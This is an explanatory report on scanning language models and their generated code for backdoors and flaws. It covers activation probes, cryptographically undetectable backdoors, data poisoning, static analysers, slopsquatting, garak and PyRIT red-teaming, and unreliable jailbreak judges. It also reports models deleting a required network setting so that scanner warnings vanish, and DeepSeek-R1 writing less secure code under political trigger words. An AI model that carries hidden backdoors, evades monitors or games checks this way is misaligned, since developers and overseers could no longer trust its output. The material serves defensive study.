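Activations are the intermediate numbers a model computes while processing a prompt. A trigger changes them before the model writes anything, and a simple classifier called a linear probe can often detect the change.

The TrojAI testers built such probes for the first 40 models in a set trained for the language-model round. They collected activations from prompts that set off the backdoor and from prompts that didn't, and calculated the difference between the two averages:

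*d* = average activation with the backdoor active − average activation otherwise

A new prompt with activation *a* gets the score *d* · *a*, which is high if *a* points in the same direction as *d*. If the score exceeds a chosen threshold, the probe reports an active backdoor.

The probes had a median ROC-AUC of 0.993 and a mean of 0.935. These figures are slightly inflated because the testers chose each model's best layer after seeing the results. Most probes reached nearly their full accuracy by about the fourth of 32 layers, which suggests that the model detects the trigger in its early layers. The mean ROC-AUC was 0.998 when the attacker's reply came directly after the trigger in the poisoned examples, but 0.865 when the reply could come anywhere after it.

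Work with sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into simpler features, has had mixed results. *LLM Forensics* (2026), from the French research institute Inria, studies models that switch from English to French or German when they meet a trigger. In models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, some features separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, but turning off such a feature didn't necessarily stop the behaviour. The TrojAI testers tried sparse autoencoders on a smaller model with the trigger word "playfully" and couldn't find a feature that clearly belonged to the backdoor.

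These probes have a serious drawback as scanners, because building one requires prompts that set off the backdoor, and anyone who has those prompts already knows the backdoor exists. Probes would be more useful for monitoring a model with a known backdoor.

Qin, Hua and colleagues (not the DITTO group) tried to do without such prompts. They assumed that the defender knows the bad behaviour but not its trigger, and that the trigger is a meaning, such as "the year is 2028", rather than a particular string. They searched for changes to the activations that produced the behaviour, and compared these with known features to work out what the trigger meant. This worked in toy models but failed in more realistic ones. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead trains a poisoned model further until it can state its own trigger.

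### Backdoors that nobody can detect

An attacker can, in theory, plant a backdoor that no practical scan will find. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves this for certain kinds of model. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it change a few insignificant digits in any application so that the classifier approves it.

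A backdoor is called undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one. "Efficient" means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, so a tester with unlimited time might still succeed. What can be proved depends on how much the tester can see.

If the tester can only submit inputs and read the answers, an attacker can plant an undetectable backdoor in any classifier. The proof assumes, as most cryptography does, that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse (one-way functions). The attacker adds a second network that treats part of each input as a message and part as a digital signature, and changes the answer if the signature is valid. Testers can't feasibly forge a signature without the key, so no practical amount of testing is likely to find a valid one by chance.

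A tester who has the weights might notice the second network, which Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide, but still couldn't find an input that triggers the backdoor.

They also constructed backdoors that remain hidden from a tester with all the weights and the training data, but only for two simple kinds of network. One of these, which uses random Fourier features, classifies an input *x* by the sign of

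Σ *w*ᵢ cos(2π(*g*ᵢ · *x* + *b*ᵢ))

An honest trainer chooses the numbers *g*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ at random and learns only the *w*ᵢ from data. A dishonest trainer does the same but draws the "random" numbers from a distribution with a secret pattern. Adding the key to any input then reverses the sign of every cosine, which reverses the classifier's answer. A tester could notice that the numbers aren't random only by solving a problem about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe is intractable. The other kind is a network with a single hidden layer and random weights. Its proof relies on a different problem, finding a faint pattern in noisy data, which researchers also believe is hard.

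The theorem shows only that some backdoors are undetectable. Microsoft's scanner and BAIT have found backdoors that researchers planted by fine-tuning. Goldwasser and colleagues think backdoors planted through poisoned data would probably not meet their definition. The proof for testers who have the weights doesn't cover large language models, which have dozens of layers and learn nearly all their weights from data. In the two simple networks, the secret is in random numbers that training doesn't change. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether such a backdoor could survive further training.

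If its cryptographic assumptions hold, the theorem does rule out an efficient scanner that can certify every possible classifier as free of backdoors.

### Why poisoned data gives less protection

In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) argues that an attacker who only poisons training data can't get cryptographic protection for a backdoor. Suppose the attacker has a secret rule that decides which inputs are triggers, and plants it by training a model on examples labelled according to the rule. If the model then responds correctly to new triggers, the training procedure has learned the rule from the examples. A defender with the same number of labelled examples could learn the rule by running the same procedure. The attacker therefore can't use poisoning to plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

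Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using sequences of 16 numbers as inputs. When the rule depended on a single secret position, the backdoored models told triggers from other inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy. The defender's models were almost as good, at 85% to 93%. When the rule depended on a secret combination of all 16 numbers, both sets of models scored about 50%, no better than chance. The backdoored models had memorised most of their training examples but couldn't apply the rule to new ones.

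A defender may still struggle to find a poisoned backdoor, because the argument assumes they already have labelled examples of triggers, which are the hardest thing to get for an unknown backdoor. In another experiment, Kaneko used PICCOLO to find likely triggers and then labelled them by running the backdoored model. This worked fairly well when the rule required up to eight particular strings to appear together. With ten strings, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. Kaneko also made PICCOLO's task easier by telling it which reply to look for.

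Someone who uploads a model to a hub can plant a backdoor without poisoned data by editing the weights directly. Kaneko cites a 2024 design by Draguns and colleagues that builds cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. The design is meant to prevent anyone without the key from triggering the backdoor, even if they have full access to the weights. Microsoft's scanner would probably fail at the first step on such a model, because the model would have no poisoned examples to repeat.

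## Can a scan catch vulnerable or malicious code that a model writes?

A scanner can check generated code regardless of why the model wrote it. A flawed database query looks the same whether an attacker trained the model to produce it or the model learned it from old programs, so a scan can find the flaw even when a search of the weights would fail. But a scanner catches only the flaws it has rules for. In one set of tests, static analysis missed between 6% and 96% of the insecure programs, depending mainly on the kind of task.

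### Following data through a program

*Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes tools that match patterns from tools that also follow data through a program. Bandit and Semgrep mostly match patterns. Bandit parses a Python program into a tree of its grammatical parts and looks for risky ones, while Semgrep uses rules that resemble the code they are meant to find.

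A short example shows the difference. Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025), in *LlamaFirewall*, imagine a coding agent that has to filter a list of users by email domain and copies a flawed query from a popular web post. A simplified version in Python looks like this:

```python
domain = request.args["domain"]
query = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE domain = '" + domain + "'"
cursor.execute(query)
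```

The first line takes text from a website visitor, the second joins it to a database command, and the third runs the command. This works if the visitor types `example.org`. But if the text contains a quotation mark, the database may treat whatever follows as part of the command. A visitor could use this weakness, called SQL injection, to read or change other people's records.

A pattern rule can flag the second line because it builds a command by joining strings. It would also flag a harmless program in which the programmer had set `domain` to a fixed value. CodeQL can tell the two programs apart. It turns the source code into a database that includes a graph of how data moves, as *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) describes, and then searches the graph for a path from untrusted input to a dangerous operation. For the flawed query, the path has three steps:

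| Line | What the tool records |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | `domain` comes from a visitor, so it is untrusted |
| 2 | `query` contains `domain`, so it is untrusted too |
| 3 | `execute` runs `query` as a command, so the tool raises an alarm |

The usual repair is a parameterised query:

```python
domain = request.args["domain"]
query = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE domain = ?"
cursor.execute(query, (domain,))
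```

The visitor's text still reaches the database, but only as the value for the question mark. The command is now fixed text, so no path leads from the visitor to the command, and the program passes.

This method, called taint analysis, depends on lists of untrusted sources and dangerous operations. Lunghi and colleagues cite earlier work in which even a mature tool raised false alarms and missed flaws because its fixed lists didn't suit the application it was checking.

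### CodeShield

Meta built CodeShield to check code as a model writes it. It belongs to LlamaFirewall, a free set of guards for AI agents, and combines Semgrep rules with simpler text patterns to detect more than 50 types of weakness. In the database example, CodeShield would reject the first query and check each new attempt until the agent produced a safe one.

CodeShield scans code in two stages so that programmers don't have to wait long. The first is a light scan that takes about 60 milliseconds. If it finds something suspicious, a more thorough analysis follows, which takes about 300 milliseconds on average. Chennabasappa and colleagues report that the first stage is enough in about 90% of cases at Meta. However, the second stage never examines flaws that the first one misses.

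CodeShield has a reported precision of 96% and a recall (the share of insecure samples it flags) of 79%. *Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (2023) published the same two figures for Meta's Insecure Code Detector, from a test in which Meta's researchers labelled 50 model-written samples by hand in each programming language. The numbers therefore seem to be several years old. They come from the tool's developer, and even on samples from the developer's own benchmark, the tool missed about one insecure program in five.

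CodeShield may do worse on some languages. *LLM-CSEC* (2025) compared it with CodeQL and another commercial scanner, Snyk Code, on C and C++ programs from ten models. CodeShield reported three types of weakness in programs written under a plain prompt and two in those written under a "secure assistant" prompt. This suggests narrow coverage, but it doesn't give a miss rate, because nobody had established which weaknesses the programs contained.

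### How much the tools find

The most careful count of flaws is in *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026). It covers 1,080 Python programs that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote for 108 tasks, each designed to elicit one particular weakness. One reviewer checked every program for that weakness, and a second independently checked 108 of them and almost always agreed. By this count, 39% of the programs were vulnerable.

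Lunghi and colleagues tested three newer models on three benchmarks and considered only programs that worked. The table gives their results for DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, the strongest of these models. They ran each task three times, so the programs are not all independent.

| Code | How the testers identified insecure code | Insecure | Tool | Insecure programs flagged | Flagged programs that were insecure |
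| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,080 GPT-4o programs | Manual review | 39% | CodeQL | 34% | 67% |
| The same programs | Manual review | 39% | Semgrep | 54% | 52% |
| 347 programs from SecEvalPlus | Security tests | 62% | Semgrep and Bandit | 4% | 75% |
| 166 web applications from BaxBench | Real attacks on the running program | 41% | Semgrep | 32% | 39% |
| 211 programs from RiskyPy | A language model's judgement | 46% | Semgrep and Bandit | 94% | 48% |

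The last column is informative only when compared with the share of insecure programs in the whole set. CodeQL's flags on the GPT-4o programs were useful, because 67% of the flagged programs were vulnerable, compared with 39% of all the programs. On BaxBench, applications that Semgrep flagged were no more likely to be insecure than those it did not flag, so its flags were not useful. The published rates imply that Semgrep flagged 22 of the 68 applications that the attacks broke into and 35 of the 98 that withstood them.

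A rule that flags servers accepting connections from any network address caused much of the trouble on BaxBench. This setting can be risky, but the tasks required it so that the testers could reach the application.

The high detection rate on RiskyPy is just as misleading. Its designers kept a task only if Bandit or Semgrep had flagged a model's solution, so the tools were bound to recognise many of the flaws. SecEvalPlus has the opposite bias, because many of its weaknesses don't follow a pattern that a rule could match. The RiskyPy verdicts are also less certain than the others. Two experienced engineers who checked 50 of the programs agreed on only 33, mainly because one was stricter. When they disagreed, the judging model's verdict matched each engineer's about equally often.

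Aggregate counts can hide these errors. Semgrep called 60% of the GPT-4o programs secure, close to the true figure of 61%, but it was often wrong about which ones. Firouzi and Ghafari report that 65% of Semgrep's verdicts and 61% of CodeQL's were correct, but their recall and precision figures imply about 63% and 68%, so at least one set of numbers must be wrong. By comparison, a tool that called every program secure would have been right 61% of the time. When CodeQL and Semgrep agreed that a program was vulnerable, they were right 76% of the time, but together they found only 30% of the vulnerable programs.

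Results also depend on the tool. *PurpCode* (2025) ran CodeQL and Amazon's CodeGuru on the same generated code and compared the findings with a public list of the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses. CodeGuru reported 11 of the 25 types and CodeQL only four.

All these benchmarks use coding tasks that are easy to get wrong, so they overstate how often everyday code is vulnerable. Schreiber and Tippe studied 7,703 files on GitHub whose authors had attributed them to AI tools. According to *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026), 12.1% of the files had at least one detectable weakness. That figure understates how often the code is vulnerable, because it leaves out every flaw that the scan couldn't detect.

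### When a clean result is misleading

Developers can send each warning from these tools back to the model and ask for a repair. Lunghi and colleagues did this while the model was still writing. When a line triggered a warning, their program deleted the line, added the warning to the prompt and let the model continue.

On RiskyPy, this raised the share of DeepSeek's programs that worked and had no warnings from 10% to 57%. The share that worked and that the judging model considered secure rose much less, from 52.5% to 64.4%. That share reached 63.5% when DeepSeek criticised and revised its own code without a scanner, though this used far more text. Two smaller Qwen models didn't improve significantly with any method.

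Many warnings disappeared because the model had broken the program. On BaxBench, the three models removed the required network setting in 79 of 83 cases, even though the prompt told them to put the task first. Users could no longer reach the applications, so the testers' attacks failed too. If the testers had checked only security, these changes would have looked like improvements.

A company that repairs generated code in this way shouldn't use the same scanner to measure the result. In all 12 comparisons on RiskyPy where a scanner guided the model, the share of working programs without warnings rose significantly, but the independent judge confirmed a significant gain in security in only two of them.

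### What the rules miss

Some flaws are omissions. Suppose a website shows an invoice when a customer enters its number. The program uses a parameterised query, so it passes the check for SQL injection. But if it never checks that the invoice belongs to that customer, anyone can read other people's invoices by trying different numbers. Every line is normal, and a general rule can't specify who is allowed to see what on each site. Flaws in program logic are difficult to detect for the same reason, since a shop that accepts a discount code twice may be doing so by mistake or as part of a promotion.

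Scanners can also fail to flag a security check that is present but wrong. Firouzi and Ghafari describe a program that was supposed to send visitors only to pages on one trusted site. It compared the text of the web address with a pattern but never checked the actual hostname, so some addresses that led to other sites could pass. CodeQL and Semgrep did not flag the code, and GPT-4o often presented it as secure.

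Scanners that trace data through a program have particular trouble with incomplete code. A chatbot often writes a single function, and the untrusted input or the dangerous operation may be in a part of the program that the scanner can't see. *Can LLM Prompting Serve as a Proxy for Static Analysis* (2024) tested a static analyser on such fragments. The analyser found 6.3% of the flaws that let an attacker run operating-system commands and 1.4% of the flaws in which a program uses an empty memory reference. Scanning the finished project should work better than scanning each reply, but it comes too late if a program has already run the code.

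Scanners can also miss arithmetic errors. A C program may multiply a number of items by their size to work out how much memory it needs. If the result is too large for the computer's number format, it wraps around to a small value, and the program reserves too little memory. *Broken by Default* (Blain and Noiseux, 2026) used a mathematical solver to look for numbers that cause faults of this kind in generated programs. CodeQL flagged none of the 90 programs in which the solver found such a number. Blain and Noiseux run the company whose tool supplied the 90 cases, so the comparison favours that tool. The solver also shows only that a harmful number exists, not that an attacker could supply it. Still, it is plausible that CodeQL misses these faults, because it mostly follows where data goes and does little arithmetic on it.

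Deliberately harmful code may be the hardest case, and none of these evaluations of static tools included any. A script that copies a customer database to another server may be a backup or a theft, and the two versions might differ only in the server's address. A script that creates an administrator's account or deletes old logs is similarly ambiguous. A rule that flagged all such actions would flag a lot of ordinary administration. To tell harmful scripts from legitimate ones, the scanner would need information about what the user asked for and which servers the organisation owns.

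To defend against attackers who trick an agent into adding malicious code, CodeShield's developers recommend using it with LlamaFirewall's other guards. They list protection against the execution of malicious code as future work.

### Language models as code reviewers

A language model can read a program together with a description of its purpose, so it can in principle notice a missing access check. However, models have raised many false alarms. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) gave models single functions and asked whether each was vulnerable. The leading general models wrongly flagged between 15% and 46% of the harmless functions. A specialised security model wrongly flagged only 9.7%, but the paper argues for building such models, so the comparison may be biased. Testing single functions is also artificial, because a function's safety often depends on the code that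 calls it.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, set a more realistic task. They collected 265 code changes that had each introduced a real vulnerability into one of nine large projects, including the Firefox browser and the encryption library OpenSSL. A model received the change, its description and the project's full source code, but no hint about the flaw. It got credit only for a finding that explained the vulnerability's cause.

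They confirmed most of the flaws by running the same test input on the project before the change, after the change and after the repair. The fault had to appear only in the second of these versions. Automatic checks of this kind settled 217 cases, and people decided the other 48.

| Model | Vulnerabilities found | First finding was the right one | Reports with no findings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
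| Grok 4.6 | 78.1% | 46–56% | 5 |
| GPT-6 sol | 76.2% | 45–57% | 14 |
| GLM 5.3 | 74.7% | 50–58% | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.0% | 47–55% | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.2% | 41–48% | 8 |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 55.8% | 44–46% | 41 |
| GPT-6 luna | 55.5% | 43–46% | 42 |
| MiniMax M3 | 32.5% | 20–27% | 53 |

The third column contains ranges because the judge didn't always identify which finding earned the credit. The differences among the top four models are too small to be significant. The judge, Claude Opus 5.5, was also one of the models tested, but an older model agreed with 96.9% of its verdicts on the reports that contained findings, and switching judges made little difference to Opus's own score.

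These results are much better than those of static rules on most of the benchmarks above, though the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. The models found nearly three-quarters of the memory-handling errors, but about half of the logic errors on average. They also did worse when an error's cause was spread over several files.

In 68% of the misses, the model flagged a file that contained the flaw but gave a different explanation. In one case, a nine-line change to curl, a widely used download tool, left a reference to memory that the program had already released. All eight models commented on the file, but four reported that the program failed to release the memory, which is nearly the opposite error. Such a warning might lead a careful developer to the real flaw, but the developer might also fix the wrong thing and stop looking.

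The test doesn't give a false-alarm rate, because every change contained a known flaw and nobody had checked for others, so an extra finding could be right or wrong. Of the reports on repaired code that contained any findings, more than nine in ten still named a file involved in the original flaw. The judge never ruled that any of these reports had correctly found the old flaw, but someone would still have to spend time checking the findings.

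Anthropic, OpenAI and GitHub all offer security reviews of this kind. Yang and colleagues compared two of the laboratories' tools with the same models running in ordinary coding programs. OpenAI's Codex Security plugin lowered GPT-5.6 sol's detection rate from 55.8% to 47.5%, at about five times the cost. With the plugin, the model reported no findings for 72 changes, compared with 41 without it. Reporting fewer findings may also prevent false alarms, but the test couldn't measure that.

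Anthropic's Defending Code, a published example of a review system, instead raised Claude Opus 5.5's rate by 7.7 percentage points on the tasks it completed, at about ten times the typical cost. It found six vulnerabilities that all eight models had missed in ordinary review, but each of those six reports contained more than a dozen findings, so a developer would have to read a long list to benefit.

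### Does a model miss its own mistakes?

A model often flags a vulnerability in code it has just written. Blain and Noiseux returned 89 vulnerable programs to the models that had written them, and the models identified 70 (79%) as vulnerable. But the test included no clean programs, so a model that called everything vulnerable would have scored 100%.

However, 39% of the programs that Firouzi and Ghafari checked were still vulnerable after GPT-4o had criticised and revised them. Specific criticism seemed to help, since 64% of the programs were secure when GPT-4o had named a particular problem, compared with 56% when it had given only general advice. In the case of the web addresses, GPT-4o found and fixed the remaining flaw once a person mentioned the type of attack, so it had the relevant knowledge but hadn't applied it.

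A second model might catch vulnerabilities that the first missed, but models also miss some of the same ones. Yang and colleagues found 23 vulnerabilities that all eight models missed. If the misses had been independent, the expected number would be about 0.05, based on the detection rates in the table. Some flaws are hard for every model to detect, so adding a second and third model helps less than their individual scores suggest. The three best models together found about nine in ten of the vulnerabilities.

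These were mostly flaws in long-established projects, so the result doesn't show whether a model is especially bad at reviewing its own code. To test that, researchers would have to give the same generated programs, some with flaws and some without, to the model that wrote them and to other models of similar ability. Until then, a different model seems the better reviewer, but if it finds no flaws, that is only limited evidence that the code is safe.

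### Packages that don't exist

Generated code can also refer to software that doesn't exist. Most programs rely on packages, ready-made pieces of code that a short command downloads from a public registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. A model sometimes invents a plausible package name, in which case the command normally fails. But anyone with an email address can register an unused name, and neither registry reviews new packages before publication. If an attacker has registered the invented name, the command installs the attacker's code.

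This attack is called slopsquatting, a word that *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) traces to Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation. The main study of the problem is *We Have a Package for You!*, which Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. They generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models. On average, 5.2% of the package names from commercial models and 21.7% from open models didn't exist. The models invented 205,474 different names in all.

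Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, repeated the study with the same prompts and five newer models. The models invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package names, so the best models had hardly improved since 2024. The only open model tested, DeepSeek V3.2, was now about as accurate as the commercial ones. All five models invented the same 104 names, so an attacker could reach users of several companies' models by publishing one package under one of those names.

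Attackers have so far made little use of these names. Of the 2,282 invented names in Churilov's study, people registered 25 within about six months. At least one of those packages contained malware, another was empty, and researchers may have registered others as a precaution. The registries also block some names. PyPI's security team said outsiders could register only 41 of the Python names on an earlier version of the shared list.

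One defence is to look up each package name in the registry before installing it. A name that isn't there is definitely an error, but the result is valid only at the time of the check, because somebody may register the name an hour later.

If the package does exist, the check shows only that somebody registered it. The detector in *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) adds a second step, in which a classifier examines the name and the registry's information about the package. Half of the names it flagged were already on PyPI as poor-quality lookalikes of well-known projects, so a simple lookup would have passed them. At least 23 of the names that the models suggested to Churilov had once hosted malware. The registries had removed it, but npm keeps a harmless placeholder under 13 of those names, so they would also pass a lookup.

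A registry check can also raise false alarms, because the name in a program's import statement isn't always the name of the package. For example, a Python program that imports `cv2` needs the package `opencv-python`. A check that looks up the import name will flag correct code, and a programmer who installs a package by that name gets whatever is registered under it. Earlier versions of Churilov's study looked up import names and also used outdated lists of packages. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the corrected method removed 296 of 1,394 supposedly invented package names, 189 of them because the model had used the proper import name of a real package.

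A package is also suspicious if somebody registered it only after the model began to suggest its name. Churilov compared the two dates to tell real packages from invented names that somebody had registered later. An older package may still be malicious, because an attacker may have registered the name before anyone asked the model for code.

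## What can be learned from testing a model with prompts and filtering its replies?

Before anyone uses a model's code, a tester can measure how often it names packages that don't exist by sending the model many programming requests and looking up every package in the replies. The free program garak, associated with the chip company Nvidia, automates this test and many others. It needs only prompts and replies, so it also works on models available only as an online service.

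### How garak tests a model

Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024) compare their program, *garak*, to Nmap, a tool that sends messages to the computers on a network and analyses the answers. garak sends prompts to a language model instead. Each set of prompts, called a probe, targets one weakness. Probes include requests for malware, attempts to make the model repeat its training text, and instructions hidden in encoded text. garak can also vary the prompts, for instance by paraphrasing or translating them.

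A run has four stages:

1. The user names the model, and garak selects the probes.
2. Each probe sends its prompts, up to thousands in a run, and garak stores the replies.
3. Detectors examine the replies. Each detector looks for a single kind of failure, such as a missing refusal, and each probe specifies which detectors to use.
4. garak counts the failures and writes a report.

garak's *Reporting*, a page of the program's documentation, describes three outputs: a full log, a shorter log of the replies that counted as failures, and a summary to read in a browser. The summary grades the model from 1 (worst) to 5, both on its own results and in comparison with other recently tested models. A good relative grade may therefore mean only that the other models did badly. Derczynski and colleagues warn against treating garak's results as a benchmark, because users can change the tests and a failure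 in one setting may not matter in another.

The summary also shows how quickly repeated attempts succeed. Suppose garak sends five prompts five times each, and every prompt produces one bad reply. The failure rate is only 20%, but an attacker who can try each prompt five times succeeds with all of them.

Most of garak's probes use prompts written in advance, while Microsoft's PyRIT has a language model write them during the test. *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (Brokman, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) describes how this attacking model can hold a conversation with the model under test while a third model judges each reply and decides whether to continue. This method can find weaknesses that a fixed list of prompts would miss, but its results depend on how well the attacking and judging models perform. promptfoo, also free, is meant for developers who want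 to test an application while they build it and monitor it afterwards.

### How often detectors are wrong

All these tools need a detector to identify which replies are failures, so its mistakes become errors in the report. The simplest detectors search for fixed words. To test whether a model will take on a persona that has no rules, for example, garak searches the reply for the persona's name.

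Brokman and colleagues ran garak, PyRIT and two other scanners on four models and labelled more than 1,000 replies by hand. In the worst case, garak's detectors had an error rate of 37% in recognising successful attacks. One detector missed a reply because it required a colon after the persona's name. Another scanner's word rule classed a reply as a refusal because it contained "unethical", although the model had just offered to produce unethical content. PyRIT's judging models were the most reliable overall but also made mistakes. One model under test wrote both a refusal and a full set of instructions, and the judge counted the reply as a refusal.

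These results are for versions from 2024. garak's developers now test detectors on labelled replies and publish the detectors' F1 scores, according to garak's *Detector Quality Metrics*. They rate a score above 0.8 as excellent, but a detector with 81% precision and recall would score 0.81 and miss about one failure in five. Some detectors have no score yet. Language models produced some of the labels, so the test may not reveal mistakes that those models share with the detector.

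More recent comparisons still favour judging models over keyword rules. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) compares both with the majority verdict of three experts. Keyword rules agreed with the experts on 62% of replies and GPT-4 on 92%. Each missed 13.2% of the harmful replies, but the keyword rules wrongly flagged 53.2% of the harmless ones, against 4.8% for GPT-4. These rates imply that about 38% of the replies were harmful. A scanner would have reported 66% using the keyword rules and 36% using GPT-4.

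Smaller judging models can be much worse. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) tested four judges on 596 replies with human labels. One was a classifier trained for this task by the makers of HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. The others were small chat models given a short instruction to answer yes or no. The counts below are calculated from the published precision, recall and accuracy.

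| Judge | Harmful replies found (of 270) | Harmless replies flagged (of 326) | Share of all replies called harmful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human majority | 270 | 0 | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 263 | 52 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 175 | 41 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47 | 3 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16 | 2 | 3% |

The same replies would make a model look dangerous or nearly harmless, depending on which judge scored them. The classifier had an advantage because its makers had assembled these replies to validate it. Gao also didn't tune the instruction for the chat models, so better wording might have helped them.

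The classifier performs worse on other material. In an older comparison, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports a false-positive rate of 26.8% for the HarmBench model, compared with about 16% in Gao's test. The difference came largely from 100 harmless examples chosen because they resembled harmful ones.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) is the most pessimistic of these studies. It compares the verdicts of four specialised judges, including the HarmBench classifier and Meta's Llama Guard 3, with more than 6,000 human labels. On average the judges did only slightly better than chance. The replies came from four models under several kinds of attack, and attacks often produce garbled text unlike anything in a judge's training data. However, people labelled only replies that another automatic judge had already called harmful. This left out plain refusals, which are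 easy to classify, so the judges would probably do much better on a complete set of replies.

Some evidence also favours large judging models. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), GPT-4o labelled 150 of 300 replies unsafe and human reviewers labelled 136 unsafe. The overall failure rate based on GPT-4o's labels would have been nearly right, although similar totals can hide errors that cancel out.

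A tester who knows the detector's error rates can correct the result. If *r* is the reported failure rate, *f* the detector's false-positive rate and *m* its false-negative rate, then

true failure rate = (*r* − *f*) / (1 − *f* − *m*)

With the keyword rules above, this corrects the reported 66% to 38%. But *f* and *m* have to be measured on replies like the ones in the test, because a judge's accuracy varies with the model and the attack. The safest way to get them is to label a random sample of the test's own replies by hand. If garak has no error rates for a detector, it calculates margins of error as if the detector were perfect.

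### What 300 clean replies show

Suppose a model fails on a share *p* of prompts of some kind. The chance that it passes *n* independent tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence, the tester sets this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 clean replies, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%. At that rate, a service that sends a million replies a day would fail 10,000 times a day. To lower the bound to 0.1%, the tester needs about 3,000 clean replies.

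Medical researchers apply the same rule when a trial finds no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them also to ask how thoroughly the trial looked for side effects. The same question applies to detectors. If a detector misses a share *m* of failures, the bound rises to

3 / [*n*(1 − *m*)]

If GPT-4, with its miss rate of 13.2%, raises no alarm on 300 replies, the upper bound on the rate of harmful replies is about 1.2%. The bound rises to nearly 6% with Qwen2.5-7B, which missed 83% of the harmful replies in Gao's test.

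The tests must also be independent. If a tester sends 30 prompts ten times each, the 300 replies show how the model handles those 30 prompts but much less about how it would handle others. NIST, the US standards institute, similarly distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on questions of that kind in general. Estimates of general accuracy have a wider margin of error because they account for variation in which questions are chosen.

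Clean results are especially weak evidence about rare failures. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how well a clean test separates two hypotheses, one of which has half the failure rate of the other. With 520 prompts, the size of a popular test set called AdvBench, the results are:

| Failure rates compared | How much more likely a clean result is at the lower rate |
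| --- | --- |
| 1% and 0.5% | about 14 times |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 1.3 times |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 1.03 times |

In the last case, the tester learns almost nothing from 520 clean replies. It would take about 46,000 to raise the odds of the lower rate over the higher one tenfold. Kaur concludes that such tests are useful for common failures, but that no test of realistic size can show that very rare ones are absent. A test that provokes failures more efficiently needs fewer prompts, if it provokes them much more often in an unsafe model than in a safe one.

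All these calculations apply only to the kind of prompt in the test. Kaur separately requires the test prompts to represent the prompts that the model will receive in use. A tester who gets three hundred clean replies to questions about cooking learns nothing about the code the model writes. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) recommends calling a test result an "observed rate" and keeping "probability" for estimates that researchers have calibrated against real use.

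Backdoors are the extreme case, because a backdoored model and a clean one can give exactly the same replies if none of the prompts contains the trigger. The test then provides no evidence for either possibility, however many prompts it includes. A tester can't try every trigger either. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10²⁵ triggers of five tokens, which would take about 300 billion years to try at a million prompts a second. Some backdoors also respond to fragments of their trigger, which makes them easier to find, but scanners that use the model's weights have a better chance because they can search for likely triggers.

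### Political words and vulnerable code

Prompt testing is more useful when the tester suspects which words matter. The tester can then send the same task with and without those words and compare the failure rates. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (November 2025) describes a large test of this kind on DeepSeek-R1, an open model with 671 billion parameters that the Chinese company DeepSeek had released that January. CrowdStrike, a security company, ran the model itself, so no filter in DeepSeek's app could affect the replies.

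CrowdStrike wrote 50 coding tasks in ten areas of security, such as databases and cryptography. It combined each task with 121 versions of the instruction at the start of the conversation. The plain version told the model it was an assistant that generates code. Other versions added a customer, a place or both, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". None of the additions were relevant to the task. CrowdStrike sent every combination five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts. A language model then scored the code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable).

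With the plain instruction, 19% of DeepSeek-R1's replies contained vulnerable code. When the instruction mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, the share rose to 27.2%. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but it is 8.2 percentage points, or about 43%. CrowdStrike also found that the code was significantly less secure when the instruction mentioned Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China.

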